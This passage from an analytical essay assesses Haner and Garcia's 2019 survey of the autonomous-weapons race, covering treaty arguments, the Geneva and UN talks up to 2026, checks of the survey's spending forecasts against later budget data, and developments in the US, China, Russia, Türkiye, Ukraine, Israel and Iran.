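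It is also uncertain whether the weapons would make war in general more likely. Scharre told Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that he could see arguments both ways. A government can count a rival's tanks but can't judge the quality of the rival's algorithms, so both sides might expect to win. On the other hand, better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder, and drones seem to have helped keep the front lines in Ukraine static by spotting forces gathering for an assault.

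### Bias, hacking and malfunction

As evidence of the danger of failure, Haner and Garcia cite a forecast that 85% of AI projects would produce errors because of bias in the algorithms or among the programmers. The figure probably comes from Gartner, a business consultancy that predicted in 2018 that 85% of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes through 2022. Gartner's forecast was not about weapons. It estimated the share of projects that would produce errors, not the share of decisions that would be wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often an autonomous weapon would pick the wrong target.

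Haner and Garcia could have supported their conclusion that the weapons are unreliable with evidence much more relevant to military AI than the 85% figure. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence systems were involved in friendly-fire incidents, which Scharre mentioned to Rodriguez as an example of what automated modes can do. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites a 2019 RAND Corporation study that found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

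Unreliability is a reason to keep a weapon out of service until it works, but not to ban it permanently. The argument from hacking has a similar limit, because an enemy can also hack a remotely piloted drone. Autonomy adds the risk that a hacked or faulty weapon will keep attacking without anyone noticing in time, and that thousands of weapons running the same software will share the same fault.

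### The case for a treaty

Haner and Garcia also point to public opposition. In December 2018 an Ipsos poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that 61% of adults across 26 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The poll shows that a ban would probably be popular, but it does not show how much people cared about the subject or whether they would still want a ban if a hostile country refused to sign.

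The hardest problem for the argument is that the more the leading states are racing, the less likely they are to give up the weapons and the more each will suspect the others of cheating. According to Rodriguez, Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic for this reason. In his 2021 article, Scharre recommends better testing, joint declarations, codes of conduct and measures that let rivals see how carefully each side tests its systems. Supporters of a ban can answer that the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions began without the United States, Russia or China and still made the weapons harder to defend in public. But landmines were an old weapon whose effects on civilians anyone could see, and no great power thought its future depended on them.

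Garcia developed her side of the case in *The AI Military Race: Common Good Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She covers military AI in general, not only autonomous weapons, and treats limits on it as a common good that would benefit all countries. She uses earlier cases of international cooperation as models, and wants scientists and campaigners to help governments make the rules. This is a stronger basis for a treaty than the survey's, since countries can benefit from shared limits whether or not their spending meets Wallace's definition of an arms race. But it doesn't explain how to persuade a government that expects to gain from having the weapons.

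International law does not already prohibit the use of fully autonomous combat systems, so a treaty banning them would not be redundant. Diehl and Lambach write that such a prohibition exists, but they seem to rely on the guiding principles of 2019, which are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon.

### The talks from 2020 to 2026

The Geneva talks made little progress in the two years after the survey. At a review conference in December 2021, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to keep talking. In 2023 they asked the Group of Governmental Experts to draft elements of an "instrument" and left open whether it would be binding.

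Supporters of a treaty meanwhile took the subject to the UN General Assembly, as some had suggested in 2019. The Assembly cannot ban a weapon, but it decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, proposed by Austria, in December 2023. Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists other signs of growing support in 2023 and 2024, including a series of regional conferences and a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. In November 2025, 156 states voted for another resolution.

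Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026, but the convention's next review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, produced only a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them. The final text leaves undecided whether any rules would be legally binding.

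Even people who wanted a treaty disagreed about the result. A diplomat from a pro-treaty country called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls it a "significant achievement", while Beatrice Fihn, who runs a legal advocacy group, complains of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Nakamitsu's description seems generous. The parties set a date and agreed to draft rules, which is more than they managed in 2021, but they still decide by consensus, so any state that opposed binding rules this year can block them in 2028.

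Even a binding text might fall short of the ban Haner and Garcia asked for, because it could prohibit some autonomous weapons and only restrict others. Bode counted 28 states that wanted a ban in 2019, whereas the 100 or so states in 2026 wanted binding rules.

The European Union did not lead as a bloc, though it had taken some steps of its own. Diehl and Lambach record that the European Parliament called in 2018 for work towards a ban, and that the European Defence Fund excludes lethal autonomous weapons from its support for military AI. In 2022 they thought the Union might champion new rules, but also that its members were too divided on military AI to act together.

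Three members of the European Union did take the lead. Before the 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium and Ireland proposed opening negotiations, along with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to ABC News. None of the seven is among the five European countries that Haner and Garcia had named as developers of autonomous military robots.

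## What happened to the programmes and forecasts after 2019

### The dated forecasts

The survey's four main forecasts concern American spending on autonomy by 2020, Chinese spending on drones by 2021, world spending on autonomous weapons and military AI by 2025, and the autonomous share of Russia's combat power by 2030. Only the American forecast can be compared with published budget figures that cover roughly the same thing. Its accuracy depends on whether the forecast of $18 billion was for one year or several.

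As a figure for 2020 alone, $18 billion was much too high. The Department of Defense asked for $3.7 billion for unmanned and autonomous projects in fiscal year 2020, and $927 million for AI and machine learning. Bloomberg Government did a wider keyword search of the same request for *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* and found 678 research activities in AI or autonomy worth more than $7.9 billion. That is less than half of $18 billion, and Congress is very unlikely to have doubled the request.

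The $18 billion figure is more accurate as a total over several years. If it came from the five-year request for the Third Offset strategy, it averages $3.6 billion a year, close to the $3.7 billion for 2020. It also falls within the $14 billion to $23 billion that Konaev and colleagues counted for autonomy over fiscal years 2018 to 2020. But the match is partly luck, because the strategy covered much besides autonomy. Inside Defense reported that more than $3 billion was for surface-strike and air-to-air weapons and concepts, including upgrades to existing weapons. ExecutiveGov, summarising the New York Times article by Rosenberg and Markoff, put the part for "human-machine combat teaming" at $3 billion, a sixth of the total. Haner and Garcia were therefore about right on the scale of American spending on all kinds of autonomy over several years, but the amount for weapons that choose their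 own targets was almost certainly much smaller.

The forecast for China cannot be checked because China does not publish a drone budget. According to Díaz's summary of Haner and Garcia, China's budget for drone technology was due to rise by $4.5 million for 2021, a trivial sum for a military that spent about $250 billion a year. The original figure may well have been in billions, and $4.5 billion may have been the new total rather than the increase.

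The world forecast of $16 billion to $18 billion in 2025 is hard to check because there is no standard count of spending on autonomous weapons and military AI. SIPRI (2026) puts all military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, so $18 billion would be about 0.6% of it. The United States had already asked for $7.9 billion for AI and autonomy research in 2020, by Bloomberg Government's broad count. World spending therefore probably reached $16 billion by 2025 if the total includes every drone with some autonomous functions, but the forecast may well have been too high if the total includes only weapons that select their own targets.

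Russia aims to make 30% of its combat power partly or fully autonomous by 2030, but it may still be unclear then whether it has succeeded, because "combat power" has no unit. Cheap drones would make up a large share of a count of machines but a much smaller share of total firepower. Russia is also becoming more secretive. SIPRI estimates that the classified part of its defence budget rose from 73% in 2024 to about 79% in 2025. Russia also planned to have autonomous systems guarding its weapons by 2020, but Díaz's summary doesn't name the systems or the sites, so there is nothing specific to check.

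### The American programmes

The United States still has the best claim to first place, although its largest budget figures exaggerate how much it will spend. Under President Biden, the Pentagon started the Replicator initiative to acquire thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in combat, particularly for the Pacific. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since absorbed the initiative. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Its whole request for drones and defences against them was $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

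Congress will probably provide only a small part of that. All but $1 billion of the group's money depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Breaking Defense reported that Senator Mitch McConnell, who heads the defence appropriations subcommittee, said it was "safe to conclude there will not be another reconciliation bill". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a spending bill with an additional $3 billion for the group, about thirteen times what it received in 2026.

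The shortfall may matter less than it seems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, the budget analyst Todd Harrison says the Pentagon meant to spread the $53.6 billion over five years, so it could ask for $10 billion now without really changing its plan. Another analyst, Byron Callan, says in the same article that autonomous drone programmes employ few voters, which makes them easier for Congress to neglect than established production lines.

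Only some of the money that does arrive will pay for autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and sustainment. That would include remotely piloted drones and the training of their crews. Quoting the request as American spending on autonomous weapons would repeat the mistake that Haner and Garcia probably made with the Third Offset money.

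The Pentagon also wants to put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

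A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, though according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. Despite the command's name, its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and a person may choose every target for many of its drones. The plan is good evidence that the Pentagon wants far more drones, but neither the budget request nor the memo specifies how many of them will select their own targets.

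### China, Russia, South Korea and Europe

The table compares the 2018 military budgets that SIPRI published in 2019 with its latest figures. The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and SIPRI has since revised its older data, so the last column is the better guide to growth. A dash marks an omitted figure.

| Country or bloc | 2018 (US$ billion) | 2025 (US$ billion) | Growth after inflation, 2016–2025 |
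|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 649 | 954 | 11% |
| European Union without Britain | about 231 | about 466 | – |
| China | 250 (estimate) | 336 (estimate) | 62% |
| Russia | 61.4 | 190 (estimate) | 96% |
| Germany | 49.5 | 114 | 118% |
| India | 66.5 | 92.1 | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 50.0 | 89.0 | 32% |
| Ukraine | – | 84.1 (estimate) | 1,501% |
| Japan | 46.6 | 62.2 | 61% |
| Israel | 15.9 | 48.3 | 120% |
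| South Korea | 43.1 | 47.8 | 30% |
| Türkiye | 19.0 | 30.0 | 94% |

SIPRI gives no total for the European Union, so the 2025 estimate here is its $580 billion figure for Central and Western Europe minus spending by Britain, Norway and Switzerland. The estimate still includes a little spending by Balkan countries outside the Union. On these figures, the United States no longer outspends the other four competitors combined, which spent about $1,040 billion in 2025 even without Britain. American spending fell that year, mainly because of a sharp drop in military aid to other countries.

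Judging by spending, China's place near the top looks secure, and it was already ahead of the United States in Tsinghua's counts of AI papers and patents. There is less direct evidence about its autonomous weapons. The main new equipment in SIPRI's account of China's 2025 budget is two prototype combat aircraft and a strategic bomber, and SIPRI does not present any of them as autonomous weapons. Bode and colleagues point to a 2019 defence white paper that describes a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which algorithms and automation play a larger part. The white paper is a statement of intent, much like the plans that Haner and Garcia relied on.

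Russia has a better claim to be a leading state than it had in 2019. Haner and Garcia suggested that sanctions might be holding back its defence budget, whose growth had slowed. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and by 2025 its military spending had reached 7.5% of GDP. It now spends more than half as much as China on its military, up from about a quarter in 2018. Much of the money goes on the war. According to SIPRI, Russia has moved towards buying large numbers of cheaper weapons, and its use of drones has grown rapidly, partly making up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles. These changes have continued despite sanctions, which have forced Russia to find new suppliers for advanced components, often at higher prices.

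All this makes Russia a leading user of drones, but the survey was about developing autonomous weapons, and many military drones have a pilot who chooses the target. Russia's experience and factories would help it field autonomous weapons in large numbers, though SIPRI's spending data can't show how far it has got.

South Korea now has the weakest case of the five for being a leading state. After inflation, its budget grew more slowly than any other in the table except that of the United States, and it is now smaller than Israel's. SIPRI attributes the 2025 increase largely to missile defence, pre-emptive strike and retaliation against North Korea. These might involve a good deal of automation, but they are not evidence of new autonomous weapons. South Korea's best evidence is still the Super aEgis II sentry turret, which was already on sale when Haner and Garcia wrote.

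The European Union's position has changed the most on paper. Without Britain it would have spent less than China in 2018, but by 2025 it was spending almost 40% more. Germany alone had become the world's fourth-largest military spender, and Spain had increased its budget by 50% in a year. But the pooling of expertise that Haner and Garcia counted on was to come through the European Defence Fund, which is small. It has nearly €8 billion for the seven years from 2021, or a little over €1 billion a year. (Díaz's summary has the Union's defence budget rising by $8 billion in 2021, which may be a garbled reference to the fund.)

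The fund excludes lethal autonomous weapons, so it can't openly pay for the development Haner and Garcia were ranking. It could still help European companies develop navigation, sensors and human-in-the-loop drones, some of which might later be useful in autonomous weapons. National governments still do most of the buying, so ranking Germany and France separately would make more sense than ranking the Union as one competitor.

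### Weapons in use outside the five

Some of the most important developments since 2019 have come from countries that Haner and Garcia did not rank. Türkiye, for example, was also not among the three dark horses in Haner's supplement, but its Kargu-2 was involved in the best-known case of a possible autonomous attack. Bode and colleagues note that this disputed incident in Libya was widely portrayed as the first use of an autonomous weapon in battle.

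The UN panel's wording is ambiguous. The phrases that Bode and colleagues quote from its report include "remotely engage", which could equally describe a piloted drone. Even if the drone did attack by itself, calling it the first is doubtful under the functional definition, because air-defence systems with automatic modes had been used in combat long before.

Türkiye would deserve a place in an updated survey even if a person approved every strike in Libya, because it has built a substantial domestic arms industry. A special fund for the industry accounted for 22% of Turkish military spending in 2025, or about $6.6 billion. This spending is evidence that Türkiye can make advanced weapons, one of Haner and Garcia's three criteria, though the fund pays for far more than drones.

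Ukraine is a harder case. It spent $84.1 billion on its armed forces in 2025, more than any European Union member except Germany, and the war has made it one of the world's most experienced users of drones. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some Ukrainian drones have software that steers them through the last part of an attack. Usually the pilot has already picked the target and the software only keeps the drone on course. Because a person chose the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the functional definition. The definition would cover a drone that searched an area by itself and attacked any tank it recognised.

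The two kinds of drone may look identical from outside and share most of their parts. Ukraine is therefore a serious candidate for any new ranking of states that could field autonomous weapons quickly, but the similarity also makes it hard to tell how many it has already fielded.

Israel should have been on the survey's list in 2019 because of the Harpy, and the case for including it is stronger now. In the 2018 figures, its military budget was little more than a third of South Korea's, which is one possible reason it was left out. That reason no longer applies, because Israel's budget fell slightly in 2025 but was still 97% higher than in 2022, the year before the war in Gaza began. Israel also received $3.8 billion in American military aid, which SIPRI counts as American spending.

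However, Israel's reported use of targeting software should not count towards its place, and Project Maven should not count towards that of the United States. A country could use such decision-support systems heavily without having any autonomous weapons, or build an autonomous weapon such as the Harpy without having such software.

Iran's defence budget may reveal little about its drones. Its official military spending in 2025 was $7.4 billion, slightly less than Switzerland's, but its budget allocations to HESA, a state company that makes military aircraft and drones, rose by 50% that year. SIPRI also reports that Iran pays for parts of its drone and missile programmes outside the official budget, often with oil revenue. A survey that began with defence budgets would probably overlook Iran, even though it makes the kind of cheap drones that Haner and Garcia expected to spread. These drones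 do not make Iran a leader in autonomy, since a drone that flies to coordinates set before launch has not selected a target.

### How later scholars have used the article

Bode and colleagues cite the survey twice in their 2023 article on China, Russia and the United States, and neither citation depends on its figures. The first is one of four references for a statement that major arms developers are investing more in technologies associated with autonomous weapons. They name China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with several unnamed NATO members. Unlike Haner and Garcia's list, theirs omits South Korea, lists the United Kingdom separately from the European Union, and includes Israel, which Haner and Garcia covered only in the supplement.

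In the second citation, Bode and colleagues call China, Russia and the United States "three of the largest developers" of these technologies, citing the survey and one other study. The phrase allows for South Korea and the European Union to be large developers too, but the article leaves both out of its analysis. This suits an article about the Geneva talks, where the three states had been active and sceptical of global regulation. It also means the article doesn't rely on the survey's rankings of South Korea and the European Union, which are the hardest to defend.

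The citations show that the survey was a useful general reference on who was developing the weapons, but they do not independently confirm its ranking. Two of the article's five authors, Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, had edited the special section in which the survey first appeared.
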